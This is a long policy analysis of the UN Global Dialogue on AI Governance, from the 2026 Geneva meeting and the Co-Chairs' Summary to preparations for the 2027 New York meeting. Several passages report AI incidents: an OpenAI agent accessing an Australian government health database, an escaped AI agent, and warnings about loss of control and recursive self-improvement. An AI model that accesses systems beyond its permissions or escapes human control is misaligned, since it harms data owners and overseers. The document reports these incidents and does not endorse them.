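- Governments should adopt binding legal standards for digital surveillance technology and AI, because these tools help authorities to monitor and suppress protesters, journalists and human rights defenders.
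- Developers and users should halt AI tools that facilitate violations of human rights law or the laws of war, especially in conflicts.

He also wanted developers to share models openly enough for countries outside the West to build their own expertise, with the necessary safeguards. He said people need "agency" and not just access, which is close to the G77's argument that poorer countries should be able to shape AI as well as use it. But Access Now wants people to have that power, including against their own governments, while the G77 was speaking about states.

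The Dialogue cannot set binding standards, and governments that buy surveillance technology have little reason to negotiate them elsewhere. Access Now could still use the meeting to find governments willing to start negotiating, much as supporters of stricter child safety rules did.

Speakers also discussed courts. The International Development Law Organization (IDLO), an intergovernmental body that promotes the rule of law, argued in the same cluster that digital technology can make justice more accessible (IDLO, *United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Samuel Arias Arzeno, a judge of the Dominican Republic's Supreme Court, also spoke that day (Arias Arzeno, *Remarks at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, 2026). Guterres had said the day before that machines may inform a judge but a human must decide. The "autonomy gap" that the Centre for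 Future Generations wanted governments to measure would show whether courts follow that principle in practice.

Access Now's demand about conflicts also touched on military AI, which the Assembly had excluded from the Dialogue's scope. Guterres had acknowledged in his opening speech that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but he still called for a ban on "killer robots". Iraq's minister told the plenary that AI should not become a tool for developing lethal weapons.

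### The UN AI Resource Hub

The second afternoon opened with a panel on existing initiatives. A speaker who works with AI companies in Silicon Valley described US hospitals that run large and small language models side by side, some built in-house and some bought. She concluded that rules should cover the whole system a hospital uses rather than individual models. Another panellist recommended learning from 20 years of internet governance, in which governments, companies and civil society have worked together inside and outside the UN.

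Three UN officials then launched an enhanced version of the UN AI Resource Hub, a website that lists what UN bodies are doing on AI. The United Nations Development Programme built the hub with ITU and UNESCO and first presented it in December 2025. The new version has a page where ministries can look for training, fellowships and contact points.

The launch had a link to the Dialogue beyond its timing. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted by consensus the outcome text of the review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which asked a working group of UN agencies to map AI capacity-building, look for gaps and report to the Global Dialogue. ITU and UNESCO lead this group, which has over 60 members. The group gives the Dialogue at least one regular source of information besides the Panel, and it covers the subject governments had ranked first.

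Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO presented the findings. The UN had 623 capacity-building initiatives on AI across 66 bodies, but only 87 of them (14%) involved more than one body. She described the effort as system-wide but "not yet systematized". The initiatives mentioned more than 190 countries and territories a total of 2,468 times, or about 13 times each. Public institutions were the main beneficiaries, and tools and research products greatly outnumbered training.

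These numbers come from the automatic transcript of her speech and are best treated as approximate. ITU's Tomas Lamanauskas, speaking on the same stage, put the hub's total at more than 1,000 initiatives from 55 UN bodies. The hub also lists projects other than capacity-building, which would explain the larger total but not the smaller number of bodies. Whatever the exact count, a small ministry that wanted help with AI would have had to find its way among dozens of separate programmes, many of which did not work together.

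The hub makes that search easier and partly meets the G77's request for better access to expertise across the UN. But it is a directory, so it adds no money and cannot turn 66 organisations' separate projects into a common programme. A mention of a country also does not show whether the help was any good. Gabriel acknowledged that reporting on outcomes was limited, so governments cannot yet use the hub to find out what works.

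### The Dialogue of Dialogues and the closing

After the last government statements, the Co-Chairs held the Dialogue of Dialogues, a moderated discussion among senior government representatives and stakeholders. The UN described its purpose as reflecting on the "key messages and practical perspectives" from the clusters and other exchanges, and on the way forward. The word "complementarities" in the session's full title suggests it was also meant to work out how the Global Dialogue could fit in with the many other forums on AI.

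The session let delegates hear about discussions they had missed, since no one could have followed all four clusters. But 90 minutes was little time to report back on ten hours of parallel discussion, let alone decide which proposals deserved more work. Participants also had no way to rank the proposals, so López and Tammsaar had to choose among them afterwards.

The closing ceremony ended the programme at half past six. Governments adopted no text, as the Assembly had intended. Immediately after the Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, an Indian research centre, brought together people from civil society, universities, companies and international organisations at the nearby Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The participants, many of them from developing countries, heard from the two Co-Chairs, according to the Global Network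 Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

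## The Co-Chairs' Summary of September 2026

López and Tammsaar released the Co-Chairs' Summary on 8 September 2026, condensing the Geneva meeting's two days of speeches, panels and parallel sessions into 18 pages. In it, the two ambassadors recount how the process unfolded, list four areas of "emerging convergence" and suggest where the Dialogue should go next. CADE announced that the summary was "finally published", and other groups had been impatient for it too. Five civil-society coalitions had published their own account on 31 July, partly to influence what the Co-Chairs would write.

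### Why it commits no government

According to the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar told a civil-society event that the Dialogue had three phases: the preparation, the meeting, and the summary with its follow-up. Governments took part in the first two, but the Co-Chairs alone wrote the summary and no state adopted it. "Convergence" in the summary therefore means that the Co-Chairs thought governments were moving closer together.

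The summary still matters because Williams and Cha have to take it into account. The United Nations had also raised expectations by promising, in a programme note for the thematic discussions, that the sessions would help to surface "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs to consider.

There is little detail in the four areas about who would carry out the actions. The UN's digital office has an abstract of the summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, with a sentence or two on each area. None of those sentences includes a deadline, an amount of money or a task for a particular government.

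### The four areas of convergence

The first area covers AI's promise and risks in terms almost any government could accept. The Co-Chairs write that AI "holds significant promise" for development and innovation, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone". They then list the same six kinds of implication, from social to technical, as the Assembly's resolution.

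The condition about capacity is more specific. According to CADE, the Co-Chairs stress the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, particularly in developing countries. The Panel had made the same point with its example of eye screening in India, which worked because clinics could treat the patients. A health ministry that took this seriously would pay for clinics and trained staff as well as software, and an aid agency would stop counting free access to a chatbot as development. But each government can decide for itself how much capacity is enough.

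The second area is the divide between countries in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions. Nobody in Geneva seriously disputed that these gaps existed. According to an automatic UN transcript, one speaker said that 5G networks reached 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa, and that Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. The Co-Chairs conclude that sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology are "essential".

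The main disagreement is over who pays. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the South Centre had asked for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". The second area contains no financial pledge or measure of progress, so governments can claim to agree with it without acting on it. A rich government that took it seriously would put money into the Global Fund for AI that Guterres wants, or let foreign researchers use part of its public computing clusters. A poorer one would reserve part of its budget for universities and regulators.

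The three lawyers writing on EJIL: Talk! argue that universal access to AI, together with the ability of governments to set conditions on it, is the one recurring theme that fits the UN's development work and "could actually deliver some commitments". They are probably right that this theme would attract the most signatures, but the commitments might be small. Wealthy governments had already accepted similar language in the Compact and the two resolutions of 2024, and in July 2026 the Global Fund still had no amount or starting date.

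In the third area, the Co-Chairs write that respect for human rights, particularly the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", from design to use. "Considered" is a weak verb for obligations that most governments have already accepted in treaties. A government could go further by, for example, assessing how a fraud-detection system affects people on benefits before buying it, publishing the assessment, and dropping the system if it failed.

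The general part of the third area is the least convincing of the four convergences, since the G77 and others had left human rights out of their Geneva statements. The resolution includes human rights among its themes, but governments had agreed on that in 2025, so repeating it does not show that they moved closer together in Geneva. The part about children has much better support.

The fourth area is cooperation. The Co-Chairs write that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and call for inclusive and interoperable approaches and for existing initiatives to fit together better. One stated purpose of this cooperation is "to identify areas of possible convergence".

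The Co-Chairs also describe the UN's role as offering "a distinctive convening platform", according to the UN abstract, though Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation quotes the phrase as "a distinctive platform". The word "convening" limits the UN to bringing people together. Washington could accept that role much more easily than the "main channel" for AI governance that China wants the UN to be.

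Acting on the fourth area would require a lot of detailed work from national regulators. The speaker who gave the figures on 5G also said that "minimum practical compatibility" would need common ground on terminology, risk classification, data protection, cybersecurity, documentation, testing and incident reporting. The abstract uses the word "interoperable" but mentions none of these seven items. Countries could introduce them at different speeds, but the speaker warned that respect for national context must not become an excuse for systems that cannot communicate.

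### Where views differ

In their summary, López and Tammsaar acknowledge that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as de Mooij quotes them in his November article for the Center on International Cooperation. These three terms cover most of what governments would have to settle in a negotiation, and they closely match the disagreements in Geneva. The EU wanted a common scientific baseline for safety, the G77 wanted development first, and China and the United States disagreed about whether the UN should lead.

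This admission is more informative than the four convergences, because the Co-Chairs had every reason to present their meeting as a success. It means a problem for their successors, Williams and Cha, who have to seek common understandings on "priority areas" when priorities are one of the three things on which governments disagree.

Neither the UN abstract nor CADE's notice mentions frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, or the danger of people losing control of AI systems. The abstract is only a few sentences long, so the 18-page summary may well cover the subject in its account of the discussions. But the Co-Chairs did not make it one of their four areas, although Guterres and Bengio had both raised it in Geneva. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an attendee's notes, records that several leaders warned of "recursive self-improvement",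 in which AI systems help to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The notes do not always make clear who said what, but they suggest that the subject came up more than once.

The best explanation is that there was little agreement to report. EJIL: Talk! found that governments often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about where states could keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The year before, the American government had also dismissed the idea of existential risk as an ideological fixation.

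Timing may also have played a part. López and Tammsaar were summarizing a meeting whose delegates had not yet heard of the Hugging Face incident, and the Panel's brief on it came out nearly two weeks after the summary. Three weeks after its release, the summary was already out of date on this subject. By the end of September, de Mooij was describing a debate that had "intensified sharply in recent weeks", with technology executives disagreeing over whether AI development should slow.

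### Child protection, from the submissions to the follow-up

The protection of children shows how a subject can rise through a process like this one. It started with no formal place in it. None of the seven themes in the resolution mentions children, and the questionnaire asked respondents to pick the most urgent of those seven. ITU's account of the 1,532 submissions therefore has safety, capacity-building, human oversight and the social effects of AI at the top, and does not mention children. (It does report that more than 500 submissions, about a third, asked for the process to continue after July.)

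In January 2026, UN News reported that UN bodies had drawn up a long list of recommendations on AI and children's rights, along with guidelines for parents, teachers, regulators and companies. Before the Geneva meeting, the children's rights organisation 5Rights led a campaign by more than 120 organisations and experts. They asked governments to ban manipulative design and to require proof before launch that AI systems likely to affect children are safe and respect their rights, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

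In a joint statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety*, the campaigners wrote that current approaches deal with individual harms after they occur but do not address the commercial pressures that produce unsafe products. They said the challenge was no longer knowing what to do, but doing it.

The subject quickly gained political backing in Geneva. Guterres announced a voluntary pledge for companies and pointed out that medicines and toys have to pass tests before they reach a child. On the second day, governments and UN bodies launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* lists 17 countries and the European Commission as members. Mediafax's *ONU, UNICEF și peste 20 de state, coaliție pentru protectia copiilor*,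 a Romanian report that draws on El País, gives more than 20 states. The lower figure is safer because allAfrica names the countries.

The coalition is based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the most widely ratified human rights treaty. Its members treat children as people with rights, including a right to be heard, and promise to involve them in the design and oversight of AI systems as a legal obligation. To keep this promise, a ministry would have to consult pupils before introducing a tutoring chatbot in schools and be able to show what it changed as a result.

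Japan joined a coalition built on a human rights treaty, although it had left human rights out of its plenary statement. Brazil, El Salvador, Indonesia, Kenya and Morocco also joined. All five belong to the G77, whose joint statement had left out human rights too. Evidently, governments that avoid general human rights language, or belong to groups that do, can accept such language when the subject is children.

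Going by the UN abstract, children were the only group of people the Co-Chairs singled out in September's four areas of convergence. De Mooij, writing for the Center on International Cooperation, also thought that child protection "stood out" among the recurring themes. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) had called it a "headlining issue throughout" the Dialogue, but UNICEF is the UN's agency for children and helped found the coalition.

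The Co-Chairs were not quite neutral either. Their countries, El Salvador and Estonia, both belong to the coalition, as do three of the four UN bodies in the joint secretariat. This doesn't make their judgement wrong, since the support was real and public, but the subject did have supporters present when the summary was written. It will have one in the next round too, because the Republic of Korea, Cha's country, is also a member.

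Mediafax notes that the United States and China, home to many of the leading AI companies, are absent from the coalition. Their absence is the main obstacle. The United States is also the only UN member state that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes it harder for a text based on the convention to win US support.

How far governments could agree probably depends on which measure they discuss:

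- A ban on AI-generated sexual images of children should be the easiest, because sexual abuse material involving children is already a crime in most countries. Guterres's pledge and the coalition's declaration both address it.
- Rules on design are harder. Examples are chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age or pass a child in distress to a real person. Governments have agreed on similar ideas elsewhere. At a summit of advanced economies led by France in the same summer, commitments included safety by design, age-appropriate AI and joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, as Tanner and colleagues report.
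- Proof of safety before launch, the demand of the 5Rights campaign, is the hardest. It would work like the approval of a medicine, and regulators would need staff, tests and the power to refuse a product. The American government has opposed much lighter international rules.

The most likely result at the UN is therefore a sentence on the first measure and a softer one on the second. That would be modest but more specific than anything in the four areas of convergence.

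### What five civil-society coalitions asked for

The *Civil Society Read Out Report* of 31 July (Global Network Initiative, 2026) is the joint work of five coalitions. Two of them, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had also answered the Co-Chairs' questionnaire. The other three work on digital rights, wider participation in AI policy, and gender. The report covers the four thematic clusters, sets out what the coalitions thought the Co-Chairs' Summary should include, and makes nine recommendations on how to run the next meeting.

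Several of the coalitions' points are more detailed than anything in the official record. They argue, for instance, that the 2.2 billion people still offline are also missing from AI training data. Connecting them would not be enough, they say, because developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones, which makes the gaps permanent. The coalitions want governments to act soon to treat data that these communities have consented to share as basic infrastructure, like cables.

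The table compares some of their main requests with the wording of the four areas in the UN abstract.

| What the coalitions asked for | What the four areas contain |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement that international human rights law already applies to designing, selling and using AI | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
| Capacity-building that covers institutions and human rights as well as technology | Investment in technical and institutional capacity; no link to human rights |
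| A "precautionary approach" as the baseline for AI | Opportunities "weighed against its risks" |
| Attention to children in education and to manipulative design | Protection of children from "AI-related harms", with no detail |
| Prohibitions or moratoria on certain uses | Nothing |
| Environmental damage as a core governance issue | Nothing |
| Gender as a basic part of safety | Nothing |
| International cooperation on liability for harm | Nothing |

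The Co-Chairs' summary included many of the subjects the coalitions raised but left out most of the legal obligations they sought. The Co-Chairs recorded requests that overlapped with what governments already wanted, as on capacity. Some of the missing subjects may appear in the longer account of the discussions, but Williams and Cha would give them less weight there than among the convergences.

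The coalitions' most ambitious request was for the summary to list uses of AI on which there is "clear or emerging consensus" for a ban or a moratorium. Their examples include mass surveillance with biometric data (such as face scans), social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and AI that meaningfully helps someone to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last example is the closest the read-out comes to addressing the dangers of frontier AI.

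López and Tammsaar could hardly have recorded a consensus on this list. Part of it concerns military systems, which the Dialogue may not discuss, and governments that use biometric surveillance would have objected. The coalitions also overstate their legal support by writing that the American-led resolution of 2024 "explicitly" backs prohibitions. In that resolution the Assembly called on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, but did not ban any particular system. The coalitions acknowledge that their read-out combines what speakers said in Geneva with gaps the coalitions identified themselves, which gave the Co-Chairs an easy reason to leave items out.

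Their recommendations for the second meeting are more practical. They complain that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation in Geneva and that governments and outside groups had few chances to talk to each other directly. To improve this, they ask the organisers to:

- attend the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls about halfway between the two Dialogues, and use it to consult on the agenda
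- keep holding consultations online and by region
- help participants from developing countries to get visas
- reserve plenary speaking roles for civil society, and tell speakers at least two weeks ahead about changes to their panels
- explain more clearly what the Co-Chairs and the leaders of the clusters are supposed to do
- create a way for people who cannot attend, or do not get the floor, to contribute
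- build closer links with the series of AI summits
- secure more resources for the UN human rights office

The Co-Chairs and the secretariat could do most of this without asking governments, but funding for the human rights office depends on the UN budget and donors. Visas may be the most serious problem, because the second Dialogue is in New York and the American government will decide who can enter the country. The secretariat can do little more than write letters and start the process early.

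## Preparing the second Dialogue in New York, May 2027

Khalilur Rahman, President of the General Assembly's 81st session, appointed Williams and Cha five weeks after the Co-Chairs' Summary came out. Their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, had 248 days to prepare the Geneva meeting, going by the date in the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes*. Williams and Cha have 199 days to prepare the New York meeting. Their job is also harder, because they have to lead governments to common understandings in time for the high-level review.

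### The new Co-Chairs and their calendar

South Korea is a wealthy country, and according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, its government wants to make it one of the world's top three AI powers and expects to coordinate the preparations. South Korea depends on the United States for its security and trades heavily with China, so Cha has good reason to look for wording that both can accept. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a two-island Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, uses AI systems built by companies elsewhere, as most UN members do.

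By mid-November the two ambassadors had not published a timetable. On 11 November the UN's page for the Dialogue listed the meeting's dates and Co-Chairs, but no consultations. If Williams and Cha repeat the 2026 questionnaire, with the same six weeks for answers and more than nine for reading them, they will have to send it out by mid-January.

The New York meeting takes place back-to-back with the 12th Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation, a yearly UN event on how technology can serve the Sustainable Development Goals. The Geneva meeting was held alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, which attracts many technology companies. The forum attracts more development officials and scientists, so fewer engineers will probably attend in New York. But nearly every member state has a mission in New York, so even very small governments can send a diplomat who already lives there.

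Some governments have begun their own preparations. On 28 October, Vietnam's science ministry and the UN's digital office held a discussion on cooperation between regions to build AI capacity. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam strengthens inter-regional cooperation on enhancing AI capabilities* (2026) describes it as leading up to the New York Dialogue. Participants discussed training, computing power, data, funding and the ability to write AI laws. Vietnam's deputy minister, Tran Trung Tinh, said that governing AI "cannot be separated from AI capabilities", because a good policy achieves little in a country without people to apply it.

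Other meetings on AI will compete for the same ministers' time. Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in their interview that a Swiss summit and a British-hosted G20 summit in 2027 would be further chances to act on what governments agree.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2026 | The UN and Barbados hold the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown |
| End of December 2026 | Guterres leaves office |
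| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue meets in New York |
| June 2027 | Switzerland hosts an AI summit |
| September 2027 | The Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact |
| December 2027 | The United Kingdom hosts the G20 summit in Manchester |

### When to seek agreement

Since the Assembly set no date for the consultations, Williams and Cha could try to finish them before May, and ministers could then welcome the result in New York. That would leave only a few months for drafting, and the Panel's next report might come too late to be useful. Williams and Cha could instead hold the main debate in May and settle the text over the summer. But the co-facilitators of the high-level review will be consulting many of the same diplomats then, and little happens at UN headquarters in August.

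A short draft in early spring, which delegates could discuss in May and finish by July, looks more workable. The negotiations on resolution 79/325, a mostly procedural text, took more than five months from zero draft to adoption. At that pace, Williams and Cha would need a draft by April to have an agreed text in September.

Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation argued in September that the months between the two meetings would determine whether the Dialogue can turn broad participation into "common political understanding". He is probably right, because two days of speeches can't produce an agreed text unless somebody has prepared one. In November he added that how Williams and Cha run this round will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes beyond its current mandate. A useful text would strengthen the case for requesting another.

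### Four clusters or a shorter list

Keeping the four Geneva clusters would be the easiest choice of themes. De Mooij notes that López and Tammsaar designed them very carefully to keep the support of all member states, and reopening the list would take time. But the clusters cover everything in the resolution, and the consultations are supposed to be about priority areas.

Another possibility is to build on specific proposals from Geneva. Rebecca Finlay, who helped lead the session on safe AI there, argues in the Fortune article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks "is already in our hands". This is true of the technical work, since Geneva produced a fairly detailed list of steps on terminology, testing and incidents, but less so of the politics, because no government agreed to any of those steps there.

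Safety used to be a difficult topic for many developing countries. Renata Dwan, who worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some of them had asked whether rich countries were using safety "as a way to prevent access". They worried about an arrangement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only a few states to have nuclear weapons. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to talk about safety and managing risk, though she says this is very recent.

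The Bridgetown summit offers some support for her view. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Safety requirements can give a small country that buys its AI abroad some control over the seller.

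Testing may therefore be one of the better candidates for a priority area. The Panel's thematic brief on capacity-building, released the day before the summit, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where they fail or are unsafe. A European government could support this as a safety measure, and an African government could support it as help with skills and computing power.

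The need is clear. Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. But since 2024, governments have avoided the question of who would pay for the testing.

### Who sees the draft

Companies and civil society groups have no guaranteed place in the preparations. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for them, warns that registration rules may vary between sessions, and that an organisation admitted to the Geneva session should not assume it will be admitted to the one in New York.

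The consultations on common understandings are between governments, but Williams and Cha decide how much outsiders learn about them. They could hold separate hearings for stakeholders, invite them to some of the consultations, or publish each draft for comment. Hearings are the safest choice politically but probably the least useful, as outside groups found in 2025, when both of their hearings took place before the draft was first revised.

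In a letter to the first Co-Chairs, the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) made an argument that their successors could also use. The letter cites language on involving "all stakeholders" that governments had already accepted by consensus, for example in the 2030 Agenda, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals. A government that objects to publishing drafts would then have to explain why that promise does not apply. However, delegates often bargain more freely in private, and some would hesitate to offer concessions if every version went online. Publishing two or three drafts at fixed points would be a reasonable compromise.

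### The Panel as a "scientific compass"

De Mooij's main advice to Williams and Cha is to use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the meeting. He describes the Dialogue as the political track and the Panel as explicitly non-political, and thinks they are most valuable when governments use them together.

Williams and Cha could follow this advice without a rule change. A member of the Panel could open each round of consultations with a short briefing, so that delegates start from the same evidence. The two thematic briefs already cover misaligned AI agents and capacity-building, which reflect much of what rich and poor countries worry about. The Panel's co-chairs could also give one of their updates to the Assembly early in 2027, before negotiations start.

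The risk is that governments begin to treat the science as part of the negotiation. The United States voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026, and a draft that relied heavily on the Panel's findings would give the American delegation another reason to object. Williams and Cha would do better to use the reports to choose questions and settle factual disputes than to copy sentences from them.

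### AI in the General Assembly's September speeches

The new round began after a general debate, the yearly series of speeches by national leaders, in which roughly two-thirds of speakers mentioned AI. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), de Mooij reports that 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from 5 in the debate four years earlier. *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (News, 2026) cites an analysis that found that 122 countries did so, and Gill puts the number at 135, up from about 50 in 2025.

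Rahman went further in his closing speech and said that more delegations had talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, as Xinhua's Shang Xuqian (2026) reported in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*. The comparison with climate change is doubtful, because his own spokesperson said the next day that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate challenges, a larger share than any of the counts for AI. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), which reproduces the UN's report on the end of the debate, named "peace" as the word that stood out.

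We also can't tell much about what a government wants from the fact that it mentioned AI. The 128 statements include one by Donald Trump, the most powerful opponent of global rules, who used part of his speech on 22 September to mock warnings that AI could "kill us all". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he also proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it "sound fake".

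Still, the speeches should help Williams and Cha. Before a president or prime minister speaks about AI, the foreign ministry has to work out a position, so more ambassadors will arrive at the consultations with instructions from their capitals. Instructions can also make delegates less flexible, so although the consultations may be livelier, they may not go any faster.

### The Security Council and American limits

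On 23 September, France, which held the presidency of the Security Council that month, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. De Mooij calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France justified the subject by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

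The heads of two leading AI companies asked governments to be more involved. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common standards for testing models, stronger verification, an international system for reporting serious safety incidents, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The testing standards and the reporting system would fit easily into the Dialogue's themes, but the ban could conflict with its exclusion of military matters.

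Kratsios answered for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". News' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) also quotes him as rejecting "new global governance structures" and telling other governments to legislate for their own people. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, by contrast, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

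Kratsios's warning applies directly to the common understandings, because moving from discussion to agreement is close to the drift he wants to prevent. The American delegation could delay agreement on any sentence during the consultations.

Kratsios still accepted international dialogue, and he wanted governments to develop their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. Sharing best practices is one of the functions the Assembly gave the Dialogue in 2025. The G77 also wants national expertise, but it expects richer countries to help pay for it, while Kratsios wants other countries to adopt American technology. A sentence encouraging every government to build its own capacity to test AI systems could satisfy both sides if it doesn't specify who pays or whose technology governments buy.

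The Security Council might also take over the hardest safety questions. Its decisions can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. As long as the United States opposes global rules, the Council can do little more about frontier AI than hold further meetings. It also has only 15 members, so for most governments the Dialogue is still the best chance within the UN to question the countries that build these systems.

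### What the US–China channel could mean

In August, Tanner and colleagues described a widening divide between the United States and China over AI. On 24 September, the day after the Security Council briefing, Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The next day, according to Axios and Reuters, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. De Mooij describes the result as a "narrow" deal on AI incidents.

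Williams and Cha see a drawback in the channel, because two governments that can telephone each other about an escaped AI agent have less need of a forum with 191 others. The rest of the world gets no information through the channel, although an incident that begins in an American or Chinese laboratory can do damage anywhere, as the Australian case showed. If Washington and Beijing regard incidents as settled between themselves, they may resist discussing them in New York.

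The channel could also help, because a government that has agreed to discuss AI incidents with its main rival cannot easily object that sharing information about them with others amounts to global governance. The Panel, Costa Rica's co-chair in Geneva and now Amodei have all raised incident reporting again since states left it out of the Compact. A voluntary reporting arrangement, with a common format and protection for trade secrets, is probably the most valuable common understanding that Williams and Cha have a realistic chance of getting.

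Vocabulary could also cause trouble. The two governments handled Trump's preferred term, "superintelligence", by using different names for the same talks. Governments at the UN must agree on a single text, and if the American delegation insisted on the term, it would reopen language that every state has accepted since 2024. Most other delegations would surely refuse.

### Bridgetown and Guterres's framework

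The Bridgetown summit gave Williams and Cha a possible agenda. Guterres called on governments there to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He wants governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Before the summit, Gill stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

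Much of this overlaps with what governments might agree on in the consultations. Gill told Goldberg that common features could include shared terminology, comparable tests and openness about serious incidents and near misses, and he named the New York Dialogue as one of the places to put such ideas into practice. Governments are least likely to agree on independent oversight, which the United States would almost certainly oppose as the kind of structure Kratsios had rejected two months earlier.

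Williams and Cha could take up the other parts one at a time without adopting the framework as a whole. That would avoid an argument over its name and over whether Guterres or the member states should set the agenda. Guterres's one-year deadline also falls in November 2027, two months after the high-level review, so governments that wanted to delay could say the framework was still under discussion elsewhere.

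Smaller coalitions are moving faster than the Dialogue. The call for human control of frontier AI led by Norway and Finland grew from 22 supporters in September to 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Access to a large market is a stronger incentive than anything the Dialogue can offer. The signatories could bring their texts to New York as a starting point, but 32 states are a sixth of the UN's members, and the others will not want to sign something they had no part in writing.

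Guterres also claimed that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Like the Advisory Body's 2024 count of 118 countries, the figure probably leaves out discussions within the UN. The consultations may be these governments' first chance to influence a text on AI priorities that the largest AI powers are also negotiating.

António Guterres's successor as Secretary-General takes over in January 2027, four months before the New York meeting, and will head the Executive Office and the digital office, which make up half of the Dialogue's joint secretariat. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report that cites AFP, says Guterres will advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI. If the successor has other priorities, Williams and Cha could lose staff time when they need a draft.

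## Can a forum without decision-making power be effective?

People who disagree about the Dialogue's prospects often have different ideas of what it should achieve. Four keep coming up:

- Binding rules. Governments and companies would have to change their behaviour, and somebody could penalise them if they refused.
- Shared definitions and standards. Countries would describe, test and report on AI systems in ways that other countries could understand and rely on.
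- Money and skills. Poorer countries would get computing power, trained regulators and AI that works in their languages.
- A voice. Governments that other forums leave out would influence rules that affect them.

The Dialogue cannot produce binding rules, and its supporters don't claim that it can. Participants at a meeting on AI diplomacy in February 2026 called the lack of shared definitions of "harm", safety thresholds and evaluation methods "a major gap", according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). A forum that helped to fill this gap would be useful even if it never made any decisions.

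### Universal membership and weak texts

Even supporters such as Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation accept that universal membership makes agreement harder. When any of 193 governments can hold up a sentence, the text is reduced to what none of them opposes. The best evidence so far is resolution 79/325, which CSIS describes as a "minimum common denominator" outcome. Its drafters dropped the idea of a declaration on AI governance and settled for "common understandings".

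One reply is that how far governments can agree depends on the subject. Agreement went further than expected on protecting children, where governments that avoid general human rights language joined a coalition based on a human rights treaty.

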